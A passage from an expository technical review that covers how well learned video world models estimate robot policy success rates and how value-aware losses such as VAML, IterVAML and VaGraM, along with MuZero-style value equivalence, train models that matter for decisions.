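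The team also edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and built the same scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble and soft toys the least. The correlation across these conditions was 0.86, though the estimates were again too low. Every policy did badly on tasks with an unfamiliar object, which made the policies harder to tell apart.

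The team used similar edits to search for unsafe behaviour in scenes with hazards, and reproduced some of it on a real robot. These findings are useful even if the model's success rates are inaccurate, because people can check them. However, a search that finds nothing is poor evidence of safety, because the model may not show an accident that would happen in reality.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, report much closer agreement on success rates. They replayed the actions from 90 real-robot sessions for each of six policies in their model, HF-WM, and had GPT-5 judge the videos. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by 2.4 points on average. The only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real success counts differed by one.

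This is strong agreement, but replaying recorded actions may have made the test easier. A policy that misses a grasp may reach for the object again, and the recorded actions would contain a clue that the first attempt failed. In a closed loop, the policy would retry only if the generated images showed the miss. Tu and colleagues also did not test any other world model this way, so it isn't clear how much of the agreement is due to HF-WM's design.

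### Completed tasks after failed grasps

A hallucinated success is a generated video in which the robot completes a task even though the same actions failed in the environment. For example, the gripper may miss the object, but the object still rises with it.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted these errors on three two-armed tasks in a physics simulator. Four policies each ran from 60 starting scenes, which gave 96 successes and 144 failures. Li and colleagues replayed the recorded actions in their own model, DreamTrue, and in an existing one, Ctrl-World. People who didn't know which model had produced a video then judged the outcome.

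| Model | Failed episodes shown as successes | Successful episodes shown as failures | Error in overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 26 of 144 | 13 of 96 | +5.4 points |
| DreamTrue | 12 of 144 | 11 of 96 | +0.4 points |

Most of the mistakes don't show up in the overall success rate, because false successes and false failures partly cancel out. Ctrl-World was wrong about 39 episodes, but it overestimated the total by only 13 successes out of 240. DreamTrue was wrong about 23 episodes, but its overall estimate was almost exact.

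Errors cancel out less in smaller groups of episodes. Li and colleagues also calculated a success rate for each combination of policy, task and visual setting, using ten episodes per combination. The average error was 12.9 percentage points for Ctrl-World and 7.1 for DreamTrue, or about 1.3 and 0.7 episodes out of ten.

### Strong policies scored too low

Other video models make policies look worse than they are. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies from the same 300 starting states in a simulator and in two video models, their own PrimeSim and a public version of Wan2.2 fine-tuned on the same set of tasks. The policies acted in a closed loop, and their true success rates ranged from 29% to 85%.

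PrimeSim ranked all eight policies correctly, with an average gap of 2.8 points. Wan2.2 had a rank correlation of 0.90 and an average gap of 8.3 points, but its errors on the three best policies were much larger.

| Success rate in the simulator | Wan2.2's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% | −12.0 |
| 82.0% | 69.3% | −12.7 |
| 85.0% | 66.7% | −18.3 |

The best policy received the lowest estimate of the three, though it was only one success in 300 below the estimate for the 79% policy. A model can therefore have a rank correlation of 0.90 and still fail to identify the best of the leading policies, which developers often need to do.

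Strong policies have more successes for the model to get wrong. If a model turns 15% of successes into failures and makes no other mistakes, it lowers the score of a policy with a true success rate of 80% by 12 points, but that of a policy with a true rate of 30% by only 4.5 points. Wan2.2's gaps for the top three policies are about 15%, 15% and 22% of their true rates.

The same model can also overrate weak policies and underrate strong ones. Suppose it shows success in 20% of attempts that would fail in reality and failure in 15% of those that would succeed. A policy with a true success rate of 20% then gets an estimate of 33%, and one with a true rate of 80% gets 72%. The estimates rank the two policies correctly but shrink the gap between them from 60 points to 39. Error rates can vary between tasks, so results don't always follow this pattern. In Li and colleagues' test, the line fitted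 to Ctrl-World's estimates lay above the true success rate over the whole range.

The feedback loop may be one reason for low scores. A policy that sees blurred or distorted images may act worse than it would in the environment and fail where replayed actions would not. The Veo model and Wan2.2 both ran in a closed loop, while Ctrl-World's inflated scores came from replayed actions. But three results are too few to establish a pattern, and the models and tasks also differed.

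Davies and colleagues then trained a policy inside PrimeSim, which gave the policy a chance to exploit the model's errors. The policy's success rate in the simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, while PrimeSim's estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. The estimate stayed slightly below the simulator's rate throughout, so there was no sign of exploitation. But the training lasted only 200 steps, and longer training would have given the policy more opportunity to find errors.

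### The right score for the wrong failure

WorldFailBench tests whether a world model reproduces the way policies fail. In its main experiment, five policies attempted 20 two-armed tasks in a simulator, with 50 episodes for each policy on each task. Zhang and colleagues then ran the same policies in a closed loop inside seven world models, and experts labelled each failure. A planning failure means the robot went for the wrong object or did the steps in the wrong order. An execution failure means it attempted the right step but didn't manage it.

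The correlations below are calculated across the five policies within each task, then averaged over tasks. The last column gives the average error in estimating how often policies fail at planning and at execution.

| Model | Correlation, success rate | Correlation, stage of failure | Error in failure types |
|---|---|---|---|
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 | 15.9 points |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 | 18.4 points |
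| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 | 17.1 points |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 | 21.1 points |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 | 23.6 points |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 | 33.5 points |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 | 22.4 points |
| Simulator, run again | 0.942 | 0.903 | 6.1 points |

The last row compares two sets of runs in the simulator itself. The two sets agree well, so chance differences between runs can't explain most of the models' errors.

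DW05 provides the main evidence that agreement on success doesn't extend to failures, because the other six models had little agreement even on success. DW05's correlation was lower for planning failures (0.456) and execution failures (0.348) than for success, and it was close to zero for the stage at which policies fail.

In a task that required arranging blocks by size, a policy called FastWAM failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of simulator episodes and failed when placing a block in 16%. In the video world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would try to improve placing, even though most failures in the simulator came from grasping.

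Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy start to fail. They selected 60 pairs of similar scenes whose success rates in the simulator differed by at least 30 points, then ran the policies in both scenes in every model. The models understated the size of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted that the policy would do better.

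These pairs are from places where value changes steeply with the state. A model that ignored the change in the scene would understate every difference, and many of the models seem to have come close to that. The experiment has no scenes where value is flat, so it can't show whether the models predict the robot's motion worse near a steep change than elsewhere.

### The same model in two tests

Ctrl-World's success-rate correlation was 0.86 in Li and colleagues' test and 0.173 in WorldFailBench, although both used tasks from the RoboTwin simulator. The way the studies calculated the correlations could explain much of the difference.

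Li and colleagues pooled all their tasks into one correlation, so a model could do well by predicting only which tasks are hard. Suppose two policies succeed 10% and 20% of the time on a hard task, and 80% and 90% of the time on an easy one. If a model estimates 15% for both policies on the hard task and 85% on the easy one, its estimates have a 0.99 correlation with the actual success rates, but they don't show which policy is better. WorldFailBench avoids this by calculating the correlation separately for each task. Its closed-loop test is also harder than replaying actions, and the two studies used different tasks and policies.

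Who runs the test also matters. The developers of the Veo-based model, HF-WM, DreamTrue and PrimeSim each tested their own model and chose the tasks, the policies and any models to compare it with. *WorldFailBench* doesn't introduce a world model of its own, and its results are much less favourable. But it tested seven other models, so the contrast doesn't show that the developers' results are wrong.

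### Errors by the judge

Errors made by the judge that scores the generated videos can be mistaken for errors in the world model. Suppose the videos always show the correct outcome, but the judge misses 10% of successes and accepts 5% of failures. A policy with a true success rate of 80% then gets an estimate of 73%. Model and judge errors can also cancel, which would make a poor model look accurate.

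In the tests by Davies and colleagues, an image classifier checked every generated frame, and one positive frame was enough to count the episode as a success. If the classifier gave false positives on 0.1% of frames, independently, it would accept 18% of failed episodes that are 200 frames long. Errors on neighbouring frames are likely to occur together, which would lower that percentage. The classifier might also miss real successes if the generated images are blurred. The same classifier scored the videos from PrimeSim and Wan2.2, so the difference between their scores must come from the videos, but it could reflect image quality as well as the predicted outcomes.

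WorldFailBench used two AI models as judges of success. They agreed on 90.1% of videos, and an expert decided the rest. People who checked a sample of the videos on which the AI judges agreed reached the same verdict 97% of the time. For episodes in the simulator, however, the simulator's own success rule determined the final verdict, so any consistent bias in the video judges would affect only the world models' scores.

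An evaluator can measure part of this error by testing the judge on videos of real attempts with known outcomes. The judge may still do worse on generated videos, which can contain events that never occur in real ones. If a cup slides into place without anything touching it, a judge who looks only at the final position will count the attempt as a success.

### Why the videos show the wrong outcome

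One likely cause is that robot datasets contain few failures. Tu and colleagues compared several models on 100 held-out recordings from a standard dataset and 100 failed attempts. They used a separate network to infer the robot's actions from each video, which let them measure how closely the video followed the actual actions. For OSCAR, one of the better models, the error was 0.445 on the standard recordings and 0.712 on the failures. The two sets came from different sources, though, so unfamiliar scenes may account for some of the increase.

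A model may also follow the actions too loosely. Many video models receive a written description of the task, such as "put the cup on the plate", which describes a successful outcome. Tu and colleagues found that such text made their videos follow the actions less closely, because the model could generate what the words described instead of what the actions would cause. They replaced it with the same sentence for every robot video: "A robot performs a manipulation task."

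Davies and colleagues report results from WorldSimProbe, a benchmark that includes actions in which the robot should touch nothing. On these actions, models score higher when they generate fewer false contacts. PrimeSim scored 85.7, Ctrl-World 77.5 and the weakest model 57.8. On a test of whether objects respond properly when a robot pushes, pulls or drops them, the best score was only 37.1.

Whether a grasp succeeds can depend on a few pixels, and errors in those pixels add little to the training loss. Errors in the recorded camera positions make this worse, because the actions then don't match the gripper's position in the video. Li and colleagues corrected the camera positions by matching a computer-drawn robot to the one in the video. On one dataset, this reduced the average error in the gripper's predicted position from 7.7 to 4.6 pixels. An error of that size could still make the model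 predict a grasp when the real gripper would narrowly miss.

### Training on failures

Recording more failures on real robots is expensive, so Li et al. and Tu et al. both altered successful demonstrations instead, for example by shifting the arm so that the gripper misses, or by reopening the gripper while it is holding something. No real video shows what would have happened after these changes, so the model can't learn from the usual comparison with one. Instead, it generates several videos for the same actions and learns to favour those that receive higher scores.

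Li and colleagues trained the scoring network on human labels for visible defects, such as an object that rises without support. People then inspected the model's videos for 160 altered action sequences. The share with implausible interactions fell from 48% before this training to 6% after. However, GE-Sim 2.0, a rival model, was already at 7.5%, so other methods may reach a similar level.

A plausible video can still show the wrong outcome. If the gripper should miss a cup by a centimetre, a video in which it moves slightly further and grasps the cup is still physically plausible. Li and colleagues' scoring network takes only the video as input, so its score can't reflect whether the robot followed the actions it was given.

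Tu and colleagues use two scores in training, one for physical plausibility and one for how well the video matches the actions. Training with the plausibility score alone tended to produce videos in which almost nothing moved, or in which the movement was believable but didn't match the actions. With only the action score, the robot followed the actions but objects behaved implausibly. Using both scores worked better than using either one alone.

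They also repeated the training with both scores but without the altered actions. On successful recordings, the error in following the actions was 0.328 with or without them. On failed recordings, it was 0.374 without them and 0.336 with them. The altered actions helped only on failed recordings, and the improvement was modest.

None of these experiments shows that training on altered actions makes policy scores more accurate. Li and colleagues compared DreamTrue's scores with Ctrl-World's, but the two models differ in many other ways. Tu and colleagues scored policies only with the finished HF-WM. The missing test would score the same policies with one model before and after this training, and count separately the real failures it shows as successes and the real successes it shows as failures. Without the second count, a model that had only learned to show more failures could appear to have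 improved.

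## Can the training loss make the model accurate where value depends on it?

Reweighting the loss by hand, as Lambert et al. and Ferraro et al. did, works only if someone already knows what the model has to get right. A value-aware loss takes the weights from a value function instead, so a prediction error counts more in training the more it changes the value estimate.

### Penalising the value error

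Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017) argue in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that likelihood training is overkill, because it ignores both the structure of the decision problem and the algorithm that will use the model. Their loss, called VAML (value-aware model learning), compares the value of the recorded next state with the value the model expects:

VAML loss = average over transitions of max | V(s′) − Σ P̂(s″ | s, a) V(s″) |²

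Here s′ is the recorded next state, the sum runs over the next states s″ that are possible under the model, and the maximum is over a set F of candidate value functions V. Averaged over repeated tries of the same action, the difference inside the bars is the value-relevant error with its sign reversed and V in place of the model's own value function. Nobody knows the right value function before the model exists, so the loss uses the worst one in F for each transition.

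The robot on the ledge shows how the loss behaves when the value function is known. Suppose value rises by 0.5 per metre along the path and falls by 50 per metre towards the drop, and the model's prediction is 20 cm too far along the path and 2 cm too close to the drop. Then

squared error = 0.2² + 0.02² = 0.0404

value-aware loss = (0.5 × 0.2 − 50 × 0.02)² = (−0.9)² = 0.81

About 99% of the squared error comes from the 20 cm error along the path. Correcting the 2 cm error would barely reduce the squared error but would cut the value-aware loss to 0.01.

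How much VAML helps depends on the set F. If F contains only constant functions, every model has zero loss, however bad its predictions. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) shows that if F contains every function whose slope is at most 1, minimising the VAML loss is equivalent to minimising the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true next states. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that, for a smaller set of functions, the distance is only an upper bound on the loss.

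A set of value functions that wide can defeat the purpose of the loss. When the environment and the model are both deterministic, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the predicted and true states, so the VAML loss is proportional to ordinary squared error. On the ledge, it then penalizes an error along the path as much as an equal error towards the drop, because the set it covers includes value functions that are just as steep along the path.

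VAML has worked on small problems. Wei and colleagues report that it gave smaller value errors and higher returns than likelihood training in an environment with finitely many states, where the model could represent the dynamics only coarsely. But finding the worst value function in a set of neural networks is a hard optimisation problem, and it has to be solved again as the model changes.

### Using the current critic

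Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, replaces the worst case with the value function the agent has at the time:

IterVAML loss = average over transitions of | Vₖ(s′) − Σ P̂(s″ | s, a) Vₖ(s″) |²

where Vₖ is the estimate after k rounds of training. The idea comes from value iteration, which finds values by applying the Bellman equation again and again. The first estimate is just the immediate reward, so it requires no model. The second adds γ times the expected value of the next state under the first estimate. A model that gets this expectation right gives the second estimate exactly, whatever else it gets wrong. The agent then fits a new model for the new estimate, so each model has to be right about only one function.

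Farahmand also proves that, with enough data, the model's average squared value error approaches that of the best model in the class, even if every model in the class predicts states poorly. For n transitions, the gap shrinks at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n, depending on how complex the class is. The proof assumes that the value function doesn't depend on the data, that the model class is convex, and that training finds the best model in it. Any of these assumptions can fail for a neural network trained alongside a critic.

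The IterVAML loss handles randomness better than squared error does, at least for a single step. In the wet-ground example, the robot's next state is equally likely to be worth 80 or 0. The best single prediction under this loss is a state that the critic values at 40, the correct expected value. Such a state exists if the critic's output varies continuously between 80 and 0, though the robot may never stop there.

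Models that generate random outcomes need more care. Calculating the model's expected value exactly is often impractical, so practitioners estimate it from samples. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) distinguishes the version of the loss that uses the exact expectation from the one that uses samples. With a single sample ŝ from the model, the average loss is

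(difference in expected value)² + variance of V(s′) + variance of V(ŝ)

On the wet ground, a perfect model has a loss of 0 + 1,600 + 1,600 = 3,200. A model that always predicts a state worth 40 has a loss of 1,600, so minimizing the loss favors this model even though it doesn't represent the risk. Averaging over several samples shrinks the last term of the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

### Matching values in the wrong states

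With neural networks, value-aware losses often did worse than the losses they were meant to improve on. In *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods*, Lovatto and colleagues (2020) tried to combine value-aware losses with algorithms that train a policy alongside a critic, but likelihood training often performed better and needed less computation. They conclude that, despite the theoretical guarantees, a value-aware model does not ensure better performance in continuous domains.

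Voelcker and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. One is that the value-aware loss relies on the critic's output at the predicted state, where the critic may not have been trained. Suppose the real next state is worth 40, and the critic also outputs 40 for some impossible state. A model that predicts the impossible state then has a loss of zero. Squared error would still penalize that prediction for differing from the real state.

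The other cause is that the critic keeps changing. Suppose that after its next update, it assigns a value of 42 to the real state and 300 to the impossible one. The loss on this transition jumps from 0 to 258², or 66,564. Training then moves the prediction toward a nearby state that the critic values at 42, and that state may be even further from the data. Because value functions have ridges and plateaus, the model can also get stuck at a poor prediction or diverge.

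Even with a good critic, the value-aware loss can be zero for a wrong prediction. On the ledge, a prediction that is 2 m too far along the path and 2 cm too close to the drop has a loss of (0.5 × 2 − 50 × 0.02)² = 0, because the two errors cancel. The next critic may have different slopes, and then the errors will no longer cancel.

A value-aware loss can therefore make the model and the critic more likely to both be wrong, as in BorderWorld, by letting the model settle in states where the critic is unreliable.

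Voelcker and colleagues tested their explanation on Pendulum, a simulated task in which the agent must swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. They first ran SAC without a model and saved its critic at regular intervals. They then trained models on transitions spread evenly over the state space, switching to a later critic every 1,000 training steps.

A linear model trained with the value-aware loss stayed stable and reached a lower value error than one trained with squared error. A neural network with one hidden layer of 16 units fitted the first critic well, but diverged rapidly once the critic changed. Its predictions lay outside the states the pendulum can reach. The training transitions already covered the whole state space, so gaps in the data can't explain this.

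Adding a small squared-error term to keep predictions near the data helped IterVAML learn to swing up the pendulum, but IterVAML still failed to balance cartpole, which ordinary MBPO could do. Multiplying each transition's squared error by a single factor based on the state's value failed even on the pendulum.

### Weighting each coordinate by the value gradient

The alternative that Voelcker and colleagues propose is VaGraM, short for value-gradient weighted model loss. It uses the critic only at recorded next states, where the critic has had training. If the prediction ŝ is close to the recorded state s′, then to first order

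V(ŝ) ≈ V(s′) + ∇V(s′) · (ŝ − s′)

Substituting this into the IterVAML loss for a deterministic model cancels V(s′) and leaves

( ∇V(s′) · (ŝ − s′) )²

This expression no longer depends on the critic's output at unfamiliar states, but errors in different coordinates can still cancel. The prediction that is 2 m too far along the path still has a loss of zero. To prevent this, Voelcker and colleagues use the fact that the square of a sum of d numbers is at most d times the sum of their squares. Leaving out the constant factor d gives the final loss,

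VaGraM loss = Σⱼ (∂V/∂sⱼ)² (ŝⱼ − s′ⱼ)²

where j runs over the coordinates of the state. This is squared error with each coordinate weighted by the square of the value function's slope in that coordinate. For a given transition, the loss is zero only at the true next state, unless one of the slopes is zero. The table compares the losses for four predictions on the ledge.

| Error along the path | Error towards the drop | Squared error | Value-aware loss | VaGraM |
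|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 2 cm | 0.0004 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 cm | 2 cm | 0.0404 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| 2 m | 2 cm | 4.0004 | 0 | 2 |

VaGraM's loss also doesn't depend on the units of measurement. Recording a coordinate in centimetres instead of metres makes its errors 100 times as large and the critic's slope along it 100 times as small, so their product stays the same. In the earlier example of a model that could predict only one of two features, the model would learn to predict y, whatever its scale, provided the critic had learned that value depends on y and not on x.

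VaGraM's weights rely on a first-order approximation, so it gives almost no weight to an error across a sudden drop in value, where the gradient is misleading. Voelcker and colleagues tried adding a term for the value function's curvature, but its size is hard to estimate and the results were worse. They also assume that the environment is nearly deterministic. On the wet ground, where the two outcomes lie on opposite sides of the edge, VaGraM has no advantage comparable to IterVAML's.

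The derivation covers only one step, though Voelcker and colleagues found the model stable over MBPO's short rollouts. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) suggests an extension to longer rollouts. Its loss scores the model's probabilistic forecast at every step of a trajectory, and the value gradient could scale each step's score.

### Small models and distracting features

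The best results for VaGraM come from the hopper. Voelcker and colleagues changed only the model's loss in MBPO, which usually uses an ensemble of seven networks, each with four layers of 200 units. At that size, VaGraM and likelihood training both reached a return of about 3,200.

They then shrank the networks to layers of 64 units. With two layers, the agent using the likelihood-trained model could no longer even keep the hopper upright, while the agent using VaGraM kept almost all of its original return. Each setting had 16 training runs.

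Part of that difference arose because VaGraM's models predicted a single state, while the likelihood-trained models predicted a probability distribution. When Voelcker and colleagues trained single-state models with plain squared error, the small networks did much better than the probabilistic ones, though they became unstable in longer training. VaGraM still consistently earned more reward, so the weighting helped too, but by less than the original comparison suggests.

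A second experiment added numbers to the hopper's observations that followed their own dynamics, with sudden resets, and had no effect on the robot or the reward. With five extra numbers, both losses still worked. With 15, the agent using VaGraM still moved the hopper forward a little, while the one using likelihood did no better than a random policy. With 20, neither could reliably keep the hopper upright. Voelcker and colleagues explain that the critic had too little data to learn which numbers were irrelevant, so its gradient couldn't filter them out. Single-state models trained with squared error also failed with many irrelevant numbers, so the weighting does seem to have made the difference here.

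The results on other robots are less encouraging. With full-sized networks, VaGraM matched likelihood training on the half-cheetah and the walker but was unstable on Ant, a four-legged robot. Voelcker and colleagues originally reported that VaGraM beat MBPO on Ant, but they later found a bug in the experiment's code and published corrected results.

The instability seems to come from the critic's gradient, whose length varied so much between transitions on Ant that a few of them could dominate the loss. Voelcker and colleagues already capped this length at the 95th percentile, which lowers the weight of the steepest 5% of transitions. The cap makes training more stable, but it also limits the weights that a value-aware loss is supposed to provide, and it wasn't enough on Ant. Normalising the networks fixed Ant but hurt performance on the half-cheetah and the walker.

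Other decision-aware losses show a similar pattern. Wei and colleagues describe two of them:

- **Policy-aware model learning** trains the model to reproduce the policy's gradient instead of its value. In a simple linear control problem, it learned more slowly than likelihood training and ended up worse, but did much better once the state included irrelevant dimensions. On more complex simulated robots it was no better, with or without irrelevant dimensions.
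- **Optimal model design** adjusts the model so that a critic trained on it satisfies the Bellman equation on real transitions. It beat likelihood training on cartpole and one simulated robot when the network was constrained or the state included distractions.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a broader claim by researchers in this area, that the advantage of value-aware training grows with the number of observation dimensions. The hopper results support this up to 15 distracting numbers, but the failure at 20 suggests a limit. Voelcker and colleagues tested VaGraM on physical coordinates and left images to future work, noting that the relevant dimensions can change when the camera moves.

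### Accounting for where the policy goes

VaGraM accounts for how steep the value function is but not for how often the current policy visits each state, because it averages over the data the agent has collected. Transition occupancy matching (TOM) ignores the slope and trains by likelihood, giving more weight to transitions that resemble those of the current policy. Wei and colleagues report that TOM did significantly better than VaGraM in all but one of the environments tested, which suggests that accounting for where the policy goes can matter more than accounting for the slope.

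Minimax model learning, which Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021) developed, includes both factors. Its loss is

max | average of w(s, a) ( V(s′) − Σ P̂(s″ | s, a) V(s″) ) |

where the maximum is over a set of value functions V and a set of weights w. The correct weight is how many times as often the evaluated policy visits a state and action as the data do. With the correct weights and the model's own value function, the average has exactly the size of the sum in the value-error identity. If the sets contain both, the policy's value error can't exceed γ/(1−γ) times the loss.

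VAML squares each error before averaging, so errors can't offset each other as they do in minimax model learning and in an actual value estimate. Suppose a policy visits two situations equally often, and the model's value-relevant errors there are +1 and −1. The value error is zero, but the VAML loss, computed with the same value function, is 1. The minimax loss is zero if the set of weights contains only the correct ones, but 1 if it also contains weights for a policy that visits only the first situation. Someone evaluating one fixed policy can therefore use a narrow set, which requires less accuracy from the model, while someone who will later optimise the policy needs a wider one.

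Dann and colleagues address optimisation directly. They describe training as a game in which an adversary looks for the policy whose value the model gets most wrong, and the model then tries to reduce that error:

min over models of max over policies of | V − V̂ |

Because of the value-error identity, the adversary can find the worst policy by solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the model's one-step error as the reward. Dann and colleagues prove a formal version of this, in which a learned function measures the one-step error. The policy the adversary finds also shows where to collect more data.

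In their experiments, this reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the learned simulator performed almost as well as possible in the true environment. The main test was a controlled two-dimensional scenario, so it's unclear how well the method works on robots. The method also needs real transitions from the places an adversarial policy visits, and on a physical robot those could include falls and collisions.

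In one form of their theory, the model's loss is ordinary likelihood, weighted by the states the adversary's policy visits. A model can therefore become more useful for estimating value without a value-aware loss, if its training concentrates on the right transitions.

### Training the model and the policy together

Eysenbach and colleagues go further and train the model and the policy on a single objective. As Wei and colleagues set it out, each simulated step contributes

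log r + log ( P(s′ | s, a) / P̂(s′ | s, a) )

along with a term that depends only on the policy's choice of actions. A classifier trained to tell real transitions from simulated ones can estimate the ratio. If the model generates a transition ten times as often as the environment does, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. The objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true expected return, so the policy can't achieve a high score merely by exploiting the model.

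However, the model that maximises this objective is inaccurate. Suppose an attempt at a task has a return of 10 with probability 0.1 and a return of 1 otherwise, so its true value is 1.9. The maximising model gives each outcome a probability proportional to its true probability times its return, so it gives the return of 10 a probability of about 0.53. Its score is log 1.9, the log of the true value. But an evaluator who ran many attempts in this model and averaged the returns would get about 5.7, three times the true value.

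Wei and colleagues report that the trained models tended to generate transitions towards high-value states, which may have sped up learning. On robotic tasks with contact and infrequent rewards, the method often beat MBPO and SAC by a large margin. Its value estimates also stayed stable throughout training, which suggests some protection against exploitation, though a stable estimate can still be wrong.

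RAMBO, a method for fixed datasets, biases the model in the opposite direction. It trains the model both to assign a high likelihood to recorded transitions and to predict a low value for the current policy. The model therefore becomes pessimistic where the data don't determine the outcome. In tests on four simulated robots, RAMBO had the best overall performance of the methods compared. As with joint training, the aim is a good policy, and an unbiased estimate of that policy's value requires a different model.

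### When the critic is wrong or the reward changes

A value-aware loss can make the model worse where the critic is wrong. If the data from the robot that fails on 0.2% of steps contain no failures, the critic has no examples showing that leaning too far is dangerous, so its slope with respect to the lean may be close to zero. Squared error would still train the model to predict the lean accurately, but VaGraM would give errors in the lean almost no weight. If the critic then learns from the model's rollouts, errors in each can make the other worse.

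Voelcker and colleagues had to break this loop early in training, when the critic is least reliable. They first trained the critic on real transitions, then gradually raised the share of simulated ones from 0 to 95% over 40,000 real steps. The remaining 5% came from the real environment and continued to correct the critic, which a fixed dataset without failures can't do.

The other drawback is that the model may not work for a different task. In the two-feature example, a model trained with a value-aware loss keeps y and drops x. If the engineers later change the reward to x, a policy that holds x at 2 has a value of 200, but the model estimates its value as 0. Murphy's point that a model can be reused with any reward function no longer applies. In the course slides *Iterative Value-Aware Modeling Learning*, Choi and Zhang make this objection and ask whether reuse was ever the purpose of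 such a model.

A similar trade-off arises for language agents. *Model What Matters* (2026) trains an agent to predict only the parts of its next observation selected as relevant to its decisions. The agent gets no practice at predicting the other parts, which might matter for another task.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that a model's fidelity should always be relative to a declared set of policies, value functions and outcomes. Developers who expect several tasks could include each task's value function in VAML's set. In the ledge example, adding a task that requires the robot to stop at an exact point would make the value steep along the path too, so the loss would penalize the 20 cm error. Each added task leaves fewer errors unpenalized, and with enough tasks the loss approaches ordinary squared error.

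## Do models trained only to predict reward and value avoid the problem?

A model can be trained to predict only rewards, values and policies, which is a more radical change than reweighting the errors in predicted states. A moving background then adds nothing to the loss, and the weight of a four-pixel ball depends on how much it affects the score. This removes one cause of bad value estimates, but errors can still be large when the policy is unlike those that produced the data, when outcomes are random, or when the rewards weren't part of the training.

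### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what such a model has to get right. Their definition uses the Bellman update, which takes a policy and any function v of the state and returns

(T v)(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

A model is value equivalent to the environment, for chosen sets of policies and functions, if it gives the same update as the environment for every policy and function in them. The states it predicts can be completely different from the environment's. In the earlier table of 1% leaks, the model that leaks to a state with an equal reward is value equivalent for the function that gives both states their true value of 100.

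The choice of policies and functions determines how much the model can ignore. Suppose there are 100 states and the model already has the rewards right. For each state and action, it has to output 100 probabilities, of which 99 are free because they must add up to 1. If the policies together try every action, each new function adds one equation that these probabilities must satisfy. Ten functions leave 89 free, and 99 leave none, so only the true probabilities remain. This count assumes that every function adds something new. A weighted sum of earlier functions does not, because a model that is right about those functions is already right about their weighted sum.

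Grimm and colleagues also prove that likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one. In the earlier two-feature example, a model that predicts only y gives the correct value for holding y at 2, but likelihood training selects the model that predicts only x.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proposes a looser condition. The model only has to give each policy in the set its true value. Many models can meet this condition even if the set contains every policy, because they can predict anything for features that don't affect any policy's value, such as static on a television. The best policy in any model that gives every policy its true value is still the best policy in the environment.

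That guarantee requires the model to be accurate for every deterministic policy. If training leaves out just one, and that one is the only optimal policy, the model may underestimate its value, and the planner will then choose a worse one. With 100 states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) deterministic policies, so a real agent can train on only a tiny fraction of them and has to rely on generalisation for the rest.

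Real models also satisfy the condition only approximately. Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022), in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, trained models with limited capacity on a small grid of four rooms to match the Bellman updates for 1 to 19 randomly generated functions. Some of the smallest models planned better when trained on fewer functions, because they could match those updates more accurately.

### How MuZero learns its model

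The best-known agent of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero (2020), which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and also does well on Atari games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched for good moves using the game's true rules, whereas MuZero searches with a learned model.

MuZero encodes the current observation as a latent state. Its dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state. Another function takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy. To choose a move, MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search, which explores action sequences in the model and concentrates on the promising ones. The search uses the predicted value at the end of each sequence.

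For training, MuZero takes a segment of a recorded episode, encodes the first observation and feeds the recorded actions through the model. At each step, the loss compares the model's outputs with these targets:

- **Reward:** the reward that the agent actually received.
- **Value:** the discounted sum of the next n real rewards, plus the search's value estimate at the state n steps later.
- **Policy:** how often the search tried each action from the real state.

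MuZero never reconstructs the observation, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the transition has no training target. The latent state can be anything that leads to the right predictions of reward, value and policy.

Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. They use this result to modify MuZero and report a small but significant improvement on Atari. But MuZero's targets come from its own play and search, which cover far fewer policies than the planning guarantee requires.

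### A wrong model with a lower loss

Jiang gives a two-step example in which the true model has a higher loss than a wrong one, using a simplified version of MuZero's loss that includes only the rewards. The agent's first action makes no difference. The agent then lands in state A, B or C, goes left or right, and receives a reward. The rewards in this table produce the losses and values that Jiang reports.

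| State | Reward for left | Reward for right | True probability | Wrong model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

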